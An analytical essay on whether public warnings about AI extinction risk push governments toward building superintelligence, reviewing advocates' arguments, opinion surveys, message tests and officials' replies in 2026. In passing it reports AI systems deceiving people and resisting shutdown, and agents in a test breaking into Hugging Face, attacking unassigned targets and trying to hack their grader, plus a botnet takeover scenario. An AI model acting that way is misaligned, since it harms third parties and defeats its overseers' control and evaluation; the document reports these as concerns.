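Partial warnings also lead to rules that companies can satisfy without becoming safer in the long run. Samin imagines OpenAI spending $2 billion on preventing jailbreaks while Anthropic sells a service that removes dangerous biology from training data. Officials would think the problem was solved, and the companies would go on building larger systems, one of which would eventually kill everyone. An advocate who first mentioned extinction after the rules were in place would have to explain why he had kept quiet about it.

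One reader defended imperfect regulation with a rough calculation. If there is an 80% chance that AI will improve slowly, and modest measures have a 50% chance of working in that case and none otherwise, they have a 40% chance of working overall. A bolder strategy with a 5% chance of working at any speed looks much worse. The calculation leaves out Samin's worry that partial warnings attract builders, but that effect would have to cut the 50% to about 6% before the bolder strategy looked better, and nobody has shown an effect close to that large.

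Samin has since moved partly towards his critics' position. After talking to people who work in policy, he wrote under his essay that it might be fine to use smaller risks to gain access to policymakers and then explain extinction as well. He had also become surer that approaching policymakers can backfire whether or not an advocate mentions extinction. People in Washington told him that some of the things he feared had already happened, though he did not say publicly what they were. He later added a note saying that the essay no longer fully represents his views, without explaining what else had changed.

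Samin still tries to explain extinction, however. In *We automatically change people's minds on the AI threat* (2025), he describes trying to work out what each listener, whether an Uber driver or someone who works for a member of parliament, still needs to hear about the danger that AI would kill everyone. He also reports ratings from only 24 people for a chatbot that tries to change people's minds on the subject. The ratings show at most that these people found the chatbot persuasive, and an intelligence officer who found it persuasive could still ask for a bigger budget.

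### Distrust of the claim about control

Some listeners hear the control claim and don't believe it. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. This was a very clear statement of the control claim from inside an AI company, but many people treated it as a blunder or as marketing, weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

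That reaction has more to do with who is speaking than with the wording. Axios noted that when a company describes how powerful its future AI could become, it invites the question of why it is racing to build it. Someone with nothing to sell avoids part of this suspicion. Even Hubinger's warning was not a complete failure, since Axios also found that people outside the companies increasingly heard such statements as a safety alarm. Most passengers would likewise refuse to board an aircraft if its maker's head of safety gave the next model a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

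Independent advocates face a different problem in that extinction sounds like one more wild claim. *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* advises people to state whatever concerns they have the courage to defend as if they were obvious and sensible, without seeming ashamed. A reader replied that this can misfire because people constantly hear about conspiracies, miracle cures and get-rich-quick schemes, and have learned to ignore anyone who says that even a tiny chance of something enormous demands their attention. An advocate who thinks loss of control is likely should therefore say so, rather than rest the case on a small chance of a huge disaster.

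Some evidence suggests that politicians can get past their doubts. According to *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, when ControlAI first showed its British statement to staffers and members of parliament, they all said that nobody would sign something that used the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed it. Many were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives people or resists being shut down, no engineer has programmed it to. This is probably one of the most useful facts an advocate can give them, because people who think a programmer wrote the bad behaviour will also think a programmer can delete it.

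A signature is a fairly weak test, and British backbenchers don't decide what the Pentagon spends on AI. Polite attention is an even weaker test. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath discuss 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus held in May and June 2023. He found that Congress had no ready-made opinions about AI and that many people genuinely wanted to learn. But somebody in the same discussion pointed out that offices hire many staffers for their skill at pretending to listen. A better measure, suggested by Samin's follow-up comment, is how much laborious work a policymaker does to help.

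### Confidence in one's own side

Other listeners accept that control is difficult but assume that their own people will manage it. Landau-Taylor's history of the AI companies is mostly about such people, although he presents it as evidence against raising awareness. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, had donated to MIRI under its earlier name and met DeepMind's founder at a MIRI event. Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to the movement, also invested early. In 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of work on AI risk, directed $30 million to OpenAI and received a seat on its board. From 2015 until 2022, the leaders of effective altruism backed a recruiting pipeline that sent researchers to these companies.

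Most of these people already understood the point about control, and some had funded the research on it. They presumably thought that AI would be safer if careful people built it, and a better-worded warning would have told them little they didn't know. This weakens the case for relying on framing, but it also means that selective hearing can't be the whole explanation. Some did change their minds later. Landau-Taylor mentions that leading members of the movement have since said they regret helping to launch the companies.

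Governments may be less confident than founders that they can control AI. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of Landau-Taylor's essay disagreed most with its prediction about military research. The reader thought that Silicon Valley would overestimate its ability to control what it created, and that "smart nerds" are much more likely than military people to think it good for machines to replace humans. They wished the movement had not believed ten years earlier that governments would respond by building AI, because it might then have tried something other than persuading technologists. The argument is plausible, since officers spend their careers expecting sabotage and disobedience. But armed forces have also built many nuclear weapons while trusting their own safeguards.

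Another reader thought government involvement could be good on balance. They estimated that the world spends $0.1 billion on AI safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable, so a government that cared about both could do far more for safety. Adding $10 billion to each would multiply safety spending by about 100 but raise capabilities spending by only 5%. The extra safety money helps only if it funds real safety research and that research can solve the problem in time. Landau-Taylor expects the movement's researchers to end up "mouthing platitudes about 'safety'" in military laboratories that are openly working towards AGI.

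A third reader suggested telling the US government that it is in a race to solve alignment, so that its military projects would work on alignment instead. This suggestion relies on officials' confidence, while the other replies try to reduce it. However, a country that won such a race would know how to make a superintelligence obey, so superintelligence would again look like a prize rather than an uncontrollable disaster.

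### Institutions that look for an advantage

Landau-Taylor's main prediction is more about how institutions will act than what people will believe. He writes that if activists convince Washington that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous to leave to private companies, the government "will drive research and development for military purposes" rather than regulate AI to a halt. He says it has done this with every powerful new technology for the past hundred years. The work would continue under new management, probably with many of the same researchers. He doesn't think superintelligence is imminent and sees no good argument for when it might arrive, but he argues that the activists' strategy would fail even if they were right about the technology.

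He does not go through the hundred years case by case. The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the technology industry, describes one example that fits. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a Strategic Computing Initiative because it wanted new military capabilities and worried that Japan would dominate AI. It did this without needing a warning about extinction, and the programme failed to meet its own goals. Biological weapons fit less well, because the United States developed them for more than two decades but renounced them in 1969.

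Landau-Taylor's forecasting record is mixed. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement, one of them then the head of MIRI, whether their campaign might inspire people to speed up the research it opposed. Both knew the argument and found it entirely plausible, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh the harm. He was right that AI would speed up, but he admits that he had pictured a contest with foreign projects on the scale of the Space Race. Instead, American companies competed for profit. His forecast was wrong about rival states, and his prediction about Washington again relies on governments behaving as they did in the Cold War. In that prediction's favour, a congressional commission had recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI two months before his essay appeared.

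The best reply is probably that defence ministries and intelligence agencies also exist to guard against threats. Intelligence agencies spend much of their time looking for people in their own ranks who don't follow orders, and an AI that obeys nobody resembles a traitor at least as much as a weapon. Senator Ted Cruz, one of Washington's loudest advocates of beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" in September 2026 and said guardrails were needed. But a government can guard against a threat and still seek an advantage from it. It could forbid companies to build superintelligence and then try to build one itself, which would be an awful result for a campaign against both.

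Landau-Taylor also denies that slowing down would help. He thinks American institutions are in decline, so a delay of five or ten years would leave a less competent government to deal with AGI. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who read Landau-Taylor agreed that the movement had started an arms race but defended delay anyway. If AI is dangerous, the commenter argued, it will probably cause some damage short of extinction first, and slower development would give people more time to respond and fix their mistakes. On LessWrong, several readers added that they want time for alignment research, which accumulates even as governments get worse. This seems a fair answer, provided the delay slows AI developers down and doesn't just move them into a military laboratory.

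### Whether the claim about power was already public

A warning can only attract people to superintelligence if they would not otherwise have believed in it, and by 2024 AI companies were promoting AGI themselves. The AI Now Institute describes the promise of AGI as central to how these companies seek investment. If advocates keep quiet, officials will still hear from the companies that AGI's power is real and that its builder will control it, but without the advocates' warning that the builder could lose control.

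But a claim can be public without most politicians taking it seriously. *What Washington says about AGI* (2026), which used Anthropic's Claude to analyze statements by members of Congress, found nothing substantial about AI from 151 of them. It concluded that awareness of AGI was not widespread and that both parties were fixated on China. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. This is one writer's estimate, but if it is roughly right, an advocate may still be the person who convinces a minister that AGI is more than a company's slogan. It would also mean that many of these policymakers have never heard anyone explain the problem of control.

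How much a warning backfires depends on how many of its listeners already took AGI seriously. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a warning convinces 10 out of 100 officials that nobody could control a superintelligence, but half of those who had not taken AGI seriously before come away wanting to build it. If 60 of the 100 already took it seriously, the warning creates 20 enthusiasts, twice as many as it convinces of the danger. If 90 already did, it creates only 5, though even that could be too many if one of them runs a defence ministry.

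The subject has also become harder for officials to miss since 2024. Axios counted 142 million views of Coxon's warning on one platform within about two days and reported that many members of Congress were calling for new rules.

### The charge that extinction talk serves the industry

Some critics think that extinction warnings help AI companies even when audiences understand the whole message. The AI Now Institute argued in 2025 that such warnings make flawed systems look all-powerful and reinforce the idea that the United States must keep them from China. It calls the result a "Streisand effect", after the singer whose attempt to suppress photographs of her house made them famous. In its view, people who warn about these systems end up encouraging others to adopt them. For critics like these, warning that nobody could control a superintelligence has the same problem as warning that its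 owner would rule the world, because both make the companies seem to be building something extraordinary.

Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. Cigarette companies responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research after their executives met in December 1953. He argues that AI companies instead talk about future catastrophe, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only these companies can control what they build.

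Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the timing. A 2021 European Commission document did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president repeated the warning about extinction, praised voluntary American rules a few seconds later, and within months was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. This fits his theory but doesn't show that the warning weakened the law. He thinks executives more likely noticed a useful story than met in secret to plan one.

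The forum post *AGI Hype* sets out the incentive more exactly:

| | Rules aimed at today's AI | Rules aimed at AGI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | Effect on companies unclear | Effect on companies unclear |
| AGI does not arrive | Bad for companies | Good for companies |

A company that looked only at this table would want politicians to concentrate on AGI. The post accepts that nobody can prove what executives intend, and that some may be sincerely afraid. But the table assumes that rules aimed at AGI would be loose, and a prohibition could be strict. Sanders and Casar's bill, for instance, would cost the companies money whether or not AGI arrived, because it would also pause work on less capable systems. None of the chief executives Tegmark invited to sign the call for a prohibition signed it. A company may be comfortable with general alarm about extinction and still fight a ban, so what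 a warning asks for probably matters more than how frightening it is.

Critics have an answer to this too. LPE Project's *The real AI threat is the bubble not the apocalypse* argues that even politicians who distrust the technology industry, including Sanders, have accepted its claim that AI is about to transform everything. An investor might then take Sanders's bill as confirmation that the product works. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further and calls the extinction thesis "a speculative hypothesis amplified by a speculative financial bubble".

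If these critics are right, the warnings mainly waste money and draw attention away from the harm AI already does. AI Now cites a March 2025 survey in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. But Axios reported in September 2026 that AI had made "breathtaking leaps" over the previous year in autonomy, hacking and speeding up AI research, so the survey may no longer reflect what researchers think. This part of the dispute is about whether the claim about AI's power is true, so rewording the warnings can't resolve it.

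### What would settle it

The first premise is mostly a matter of logic and honesty. Evidence might show that an advocate can get by with a shorter description of AI's power, but not that a call for a ban can do without one. The other premises, and the charge that extinction talk helps the industry, are claims about how people behave:

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
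|---|---|---|
| Officials mostly hear about power | After a briefing on both claims, their notes and questions are mainly about capability | They bring up loss of control about as often |
| They distrust the claim about control | They doubt it whoever makes it | More of them believe it when the speaker has nothing to sell |
| They trust their own side | They think a rival would lose control but their own engineers would not | They give both about the same odds |
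| Security agencies respond by building | After briefings, they spend more on developing AGI than similar agencies without briefings | They spend more on verification and restrictions instead |
| The warning made the difference | Documents from the start of a project cite it | They cite a company's products or a rival's plans |
| Extinction talk serves the industry | Rules on present harms weaken and investment rises after prominent warnings, more than elsewhere | Governments restrict the companies, and the companies lobby against the warnings' demands |

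Researchers could test the claims about hearing and trust fairly cheaply by giving randomly chosen officials one of several briefings, such as a partial warning about hackers, a full explanation of loss of control, or a company's description of AGI with no warning. A week later, they could ask the officials to write down what they remembered and what they would recommend. If Samin is right, the partial warning should produce more requests for a national AI programme than the full explanation. If even the full explanation produced more of these requests than the company's description, that would be evidence that reframing the warning can't stop it from encouraging such programmes.

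Agencies' behaviour is harder to test, because they keep budgets secret and rarely explain why they started a project. Landau-Taylor's prediction should still become easier to judge with time. He is wrong if the US government accepts the warning, restricts the companies and starts no military programme to build AGI. If it does start one, historians will have to find out whether the officials who approved it were responding to activists, the companies or reports about China.

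## What surveys and experiments show about how the public hears the warning

If Samin is right that people hear about AI's power much more clearly than about its danger, frightening them might make them want more AI. A large survey from early 2026 found a pattern a little like this, although its respondents didn't read any warnings. Other researchers have tested warnings directly, mostly to find out which ones get people to act.

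### Worry about AI and support for military AI

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, report a survey of 9,000 adults, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The polling company Ipsos ran it online between January and March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Respondents also said how far they agreed with four statements about AI's risks:

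- AI is likely to cause widespread unemployment.
- People risk losing control over their lives as AI makes more decisions.
- AI will help political parties manipulate voters.
- Unchecked AI development could threaten humanity's existence.

Before collecting data, Jungherr and colleagues registered a prediction that people who saw more risk in AI would be less supportive of military AI. Instead, with other attitudes held equal, each extra point on the seven-point risk scale went with 0.10 points more support. Someone at the top of the risk scale would be only about 0.6 points more supportive than someone at the bottom. Each extra point on a similar scale of AI's benefits went with 0.45 points more support, and each extra point of willingness to use military force went with 0.17.

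The table puts three of the attitudes on a common scale so that they can be compared. Positive numbers mean more support.

| Attitude | All six military uses | The system that kills without human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Sees benefits in AI | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Sees risks in AI | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Rejects lethal autonomous weapons on principle | −0.02 | −0.17 |

Jungherr and colleagues suggest two explanations for the result on risk. Some respondents may worry about AI because they think it is powerful, and conclude that their country needs it because enemy countries will have it. This is close to what Samin fears. Alternatively, people who follow the subject may think AI matters a great deal, for good and ill. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because it measured attitudes only once and found a correlation.

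The figure of 0.10 compares people who see equal benefits in AI, so it also doesn't show that worried people are more supportive overall. By the same estimates, someone who is one point more worried and a quarter of a point less optimistic about the benefits would be slightly less supportive. A warning that made people both more worried and less optimistic could therefore reduce support for military AI, even if the survey is correct.

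The survey also did not measure belief in the control claim. One of the four statements mentions losing control, but it is about people's control over their own lives. Someone could agree with it completely while assuming that a company or an army controls every AI system. The published association is with the average of all four statements, so answers about unemployment may contribute as much to it as answers about extinction.

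Some results are more encouraging for advocates who want to talk about control. The statement that machines should never decide about life and death without human control averaged between 6.1 and 6.2 out of 7 in Germany, France, Britain and Italy. The system that kills without human intervention was the least popular of the six uses in every country. In Britain it averaged 3.89, compared with 5.08 for the satellite images. Advocates therefore don't need to teach the public that human control matters. But people who reject lethal autonomous weapons on principle supported military AI as a whole almost as much as other people did, so their objection may not extend to a programme that promises to keep a human in charge.

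### What people believe before anyone warns them

Many people seem to accept part of the power claim without finding it alarming. In a survey quoted by Wilson, who argues for more public outreach, 67% of adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people, but 72% worried little or not at all about its risks. So at least 39% must have held both views. They may have expected people to stay in control, or thought such AI was a long way off. The percentages don't show which, and an advocate would need a different message for each.

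Beliefs about extinction depend heavily on how pollsters ask. In the same survey, 22% thought it moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. A YouGov poll that Wilson also quotes found that 44% thought AI-caused extinction very or somewhat likely. But when Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting answers, only an estimated 9% mentioned AI. Climate change came up in 58% of answers, nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in 42%, and pandemics in 37%.

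Jungherr's British respondents, who were given a statement to rate, gave an average of 5.60 out of 7 to the idea that unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence. They agreed with that more than with the statement about unemployment. The surveys probably differ because many people will agree that AI could be an existential threat if someone says so, but few think of it themselves. It is also easy to agree that something "could" happen. Opinion may have shifted between 2024 and 2026 as well, but that is a less likely explanation.

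Estimates of concern about loss of control also conflict. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, put it at around 60% in various polls and say it is holding steady. They cite a five-country survey by the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work. Campaigners have cited the same foundation as the source for a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. The questions were presumably different, which is a reason not to give either number much weight.

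Politicians and the public also talk about AI differently. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) draws on focus groups and a survey of 2,911 British adults from December 2025. Asked to describe AI in their own words, people mentioned brains, machines, monsters and fakes, while politicians and other elites talked of journeys, races and war. The slogan "no one wins" makes sense as a reply to talk of a race or a war, but most of the public doesn't describe AI that way. The slogan may still suit a minister who thinks he is in a race, but people who already imagine AI as a monster might respond better to a warning that those who have it can't control it.

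### Message tests in which extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaigning and policy organizations, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI they found most compelling. They wanted to learn what would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

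Of the six message themes, jobs ranked first and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth. A message's theme also mattered more than its tactic, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes better wording will make the public care about extinction.

The test provides less evidence about the control claim, because neither loss of control nor an international race was a separate theme. A message about builders who can't switch off their system might do better or worse than one about everyone dying. The ranking is also relative, so a message can persuade many people and still come last. The fieldwork took place on 20 and 21 October 2025, just before the Statement on Superintelligence appeared and months before AI agents began breaking into companies.

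Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This could worry anyone trying not to advertise a prize, because of the six themes, weapons are the easiest to imagine owning, and the people who liked these messages best may be the most inclined to want a national arsenal. But respondents said only what they found compelling, and were not asked whether they wanted their own country to build the weapons.

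Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why warnings about extinction fail. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage most easily with things that relate to their own experience. Their test didn't separate these explanations, though each would call for different wording. If the problem is that people avoid thinking about death, advocates can talk about losing control and leave out dying, but if it is that the risk feels remote, they need an example that people recognize.

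The obvious counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that it affected public opinion, but reply that its viewers knew about Hiroshima and that millions of people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. By the same reasoning, the incidents of 2026 may have made loss of control easier to imagine, although a break-in at a software company is far less severe than the bombing of Hiroshima.

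Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, wanted to measure action as well as opinion. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it planned to assign people at random to different AI harms and see whether they would take actions such as signing a petition or joining a campaign. In the trial it reported in March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about the harms. Extinction came last again, scoring 14 on an index of willingness to act, compared with 100 for environmental harms, 58 for job losses and 38 for damage to relationships. More than a quarter of the participants then signed a real petition for AI regulation.

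The two studies' results differ on jobs, which came first in the American ranking but scored much lower than environmental harms in the British trial. The countries may differ, or people may care about their jobs without seeing them as something to campaign about. In American focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people often considered retraining their own responsibility, which supports the second explanation. But extinction came last in both studies, despite their different methods and countries, which is fairly good evidence that it is a poor way to open a mass campaign.

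Warnings about extinction can still affect people's concerns. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi ran experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and found that reading about existential risk made them more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. This is evidence against the charge that talk of extinction makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor to ordinary readers. A parliament with time for only one AI bill might still neglect the immediate harms.

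### Advice to open with something else

In 2026 a technology founder who had recently taken up AI safety drew on findings like these to advise campaigners to open with harms that people can already see, such as the effects of data centres on local water supplies and of chatbots on children. Once the public is organized, the founder argued, experts can turn the pressure into rules on testing and oversight that also apply to the most advanced AI. The founder made an exception for politicians, because ControlAI had won over more than a hundred of them by warning about the risk of extinction.

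About 300 people came to PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because signing a petition is much easier than going to a protest. It also compares a global problem with a plan that a local authority could turn down.

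Britain's Online Safety Act is a better precedent. After the death of Molly Russell, a girl who had seen harmful content on Instagram, the public first focused on children and social media. But the law that followed also covered platform design and gave a regulator powers that ministers have since extended. The founder admits it is unproven that concern about data centres could grow into rules on superintelligence in the same way.

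This strategy would avoid advertising a prize, since data centre noise gives governments no reason to start an arms race. But it would do so by leaving out both the power claim and the control claim, so Samin's objection to partial warnings applies. Politicians could pass rules on water use and children's chatbots and still let companies build a superintelligence.

Stone's tests suggest a way to make the control claim more concrete. British respondents rated five policy messages moment by moment on a scale from 0 to 100. The highest-scoring messages named someone responsible, a tangible consequence and a remedy. Messages that offered hope without naming who would deliver it did well at first but lost support when people thought about them.

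By that standard, "no one wins" is incomplete because it has a consequence but no culprit or remedy. "AI companies are building systems they don't know how to control, and Parliament should forbid it" has all three. But the messages Stone describes were about topics like copyright, infrastructure and protections for workers, so applying the same pattern to superintelligence is a guess. Naming the companies also brings back some of the power claim, since people may wonder what the companies expect to gain.

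### An hour with the full argument

Testing a slogan may not show how people respond to an argument that takes time to explain. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a talk Soares gave at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

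People answered the same questions on their phones before and after. The main one asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that the companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers could be matched, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine gave a higher answer afterwards, six gave a lower one and 54 didn't change. The people who knew least about the subject moved most:

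| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Went up | Went down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One other person had heard nothing about it before.) The newcomers may have changed their answers because the argument was new to them, or because they were less able to see its flaws. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better placed to weigh Kestin's objections, such as that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human values better. There were only ten experts, two of whom changed their answers, so the figures can't show which explanation is right.

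This audience was unusual, and people who chose to attend a talk about a book with that title were probably ready to be convinced. Their average estimate before the talk was already three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023. In the Harvard survey, 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

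The design also makes the effect of the talk hard to measure. There was no comparison group that heard a different talk or none. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if they left early because they were unimpressed, the 89 who remained would make the talk look more persuasive than it was. Some people may also have given the answer they thought the organizers wanted, although the survey was anonymous. Soares, who gave the talk, was also one of the two people who analysed the results.

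Nobody asked the audience what should happen next, so the survey can't show whether the warning also advertised a prize. A person could have left more afraid of AI and also more convinced that the United States must build it before China does, and would still have counted as a success. Researchers could follow up by asking listeners whether they want their own government to build superintelligence and whether they think anyone could control it.

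### Support for rules and support for a ban

People who favour regulating AI don't necessarily favour prohibiting superintelligence. In the survey behind *The UK AI Compass*, 85% chose a statement in favour of strong laws to "force companies to make AI safe and secure", while 10% preferred to trust companies to innovate responsibly. YouGov collected the data, and philanthropic donors paid for the study. The first statement implies that companies can make AI safe if a law forces them to, which contradicts the control claim in the case of superintelligence. Someone who chose it might want licences and inspections but see no need for a ban.

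The same survey found that 80% had little or no trust in the British government's ability to control AI. Many people will therefore agree with an advocate who says that nobody is in control, but some will be thinking of weak politicians rather than machines that resist being switched off. A stronger government that built its own superintelligence could satisfy those voters. Stone also reports that, in questions about Britain's control over its own technology, presenting the United States as the rival motivated people, while presenting China as the rival polarized them. British campaigners therefore can't assume that talk of a race with China will unite the public behind either building superintelligence or stopping its development.

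Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment to find out what kind of AI regulation people want. In December 2025 they showed pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war to 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Because these features were combined at random, the researchers could work out how much each one affected people's choices.

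Safety mattered most to respondents, who chose proposals that aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals that aimed at innovation. That gap was about four times the gap for either of the other two features. The preference held for military AI as well, even though the introduction to that part of the survey had mentioned battlefield advantage alongside the risks. Battlefield advantage is a prize, but a much smaller one than superintelligence.

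People who thought AI was riskier had a stronger preference for safety. Jungherr found that such people were also slightly more supportive of military AI. These findings are compatible, since someone may want the army to have AI because other armies will, and also want strict rules on its use. Many people take that view of nuclear weapons. A warning that raised people's fears could strengthen both wishes, and a government could satisfy both with a carefully supervised military programme. Advocates of a prohibition need to persuade these people that supervision wouldn't work.

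The results are less helpful for a ban that the United States and China would have to agree on. Chinese respondents' preference for safety was too small to be statistically significant. They preferred national to international regulation, while Americans had no clear preference. But the experiment dealt with ordinary uses of AI, and people who don't want an international body to regulate their office software might feel differently about a system that could kill them no matter where it was built.

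### What is missing about officials

None of these studies compares the control claim with the power claim, among either officials or the public. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs preferred safety to innovation less strongly than others did. Officials probably resemble this group more than they resemble the average citizen. Stone found that politicians talk of races and war, which suggests that they, too, may be less receptive to a warning than the public is. Both findings are indirect, however, and the British parliamentarians who signed ControlAI's statement are evidence that at least some politicians take extinction seriously.

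The public studies also concern a different kind of failure. A citizen who ranks extinction last isn't interested enough in the warning to act, while Samin worries about listeners who become too interested in the wrong part of it. A campaign could use the message tests to hold the public's interest and still not know whether the same words would lead a defence ministry to ask for a bigger budget.

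## What officials and company leaders said in reply

No researcher has compared how the two claims affect officials, but in September 2026 several powerful people responded publicly to a warning about AI. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to slow down. Altman agreed the same day, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. By Sunday Trump had refused (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). Later that month China's president, Xi Jinping, spoke about AI during a visit to Washington (Mint, *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is quoted at length in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

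These replies are evidence of uptake, the part of a warning that an audience repeats or acts on. In the table, speakers count as repeating the power claim if they treat advanced AI as a source of great power, and the control claim if they accept that people might be unable to control it. Xi and the signers of the accord repeated neither claim, since they promised that people would keep control.

| Speaker | Date and setting | Words | What the speaker repeated | Source |
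|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 12 September, essay | Self-improving AI "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems" | Both claims | Amodei |
| Sam Altman | 12 September, post on X | "we need to pace the frontier" | Neither claim directly | The Indian Express |
| Donald Trump | 13 September, to reporters at his golf resort in Ireland | "whoever wins AI, wins" | Power | WYSO |
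| Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House | 13 September, CNN interview | "we will lose the race to China" | Power | WYSO |
| Xi Jinping | 23–25 September, visit to Washington | "always under human control" | A promise of control | Mint |
| Trump and six executives | 29 September, accord | "the technology is operating as intended" | A promise of control | IANS |
| Alex Sobel, British MP | September, Parliament | "under no one's command" | Both claims | Pinsent Masons |

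### Amodei's essay and his rivals

Amodei's main example needs both claims. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Amodei writes that a swarm with "greater capabilities but a similar level of misalignment" could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, by September 2027 at the latest, such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An intelligence agency might like to own a botnet that size, but it would have little reason to think the agents Amodei describes would take its orders, since they attacked targets nobody had given them and tried to hack the system that graded their work.

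The rest of the essay still presents AI as a prize. It opens with the hope that AI will cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. Amodei argues that not building AI might place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", and that companies could slow down together "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". According to The Indian Express, he also renews his call for chip controls on China. An official could fairly summarize these passages as advice to slow down a little and stay ahead, which is a very different message from "no one wins".

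"Pacing the frontier" is also the name of a letter that AI company employees published in July 2026, which Amodei links to. The phrase suits people who work at these companies because it doesn't imply that they should stop. But it still suggests a race, since runners pace themselves to finish one. It also doesn't mention danger or loss of control, so repeating only the slogan, as Altman did in the sentence quoted above, doesn't warn people about either.

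Altman promised to act on part of Amodei's plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Musk first replied "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about loss of control, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. Google DeepMind's Hassabis also supported more controlled development, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'* (2026). Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed Amodei's plan.

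The control claim, which Amodei had worded with some care, also lost some of its force as journalists retold it. The same Outlook India article describes the Hugging Face attack as the behaviour of an agent in "a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face", and The Indian Express calls it an "experiment". Readers could easily think that Hugging Face had agreed to take part, when it was the victim.

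Other readers focused on who was giving the warning. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Amodei's company is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. He thinks people should take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power. Karpf therefore reads the essay as a warning about the power of AI companies and their leaders, including Amodei.

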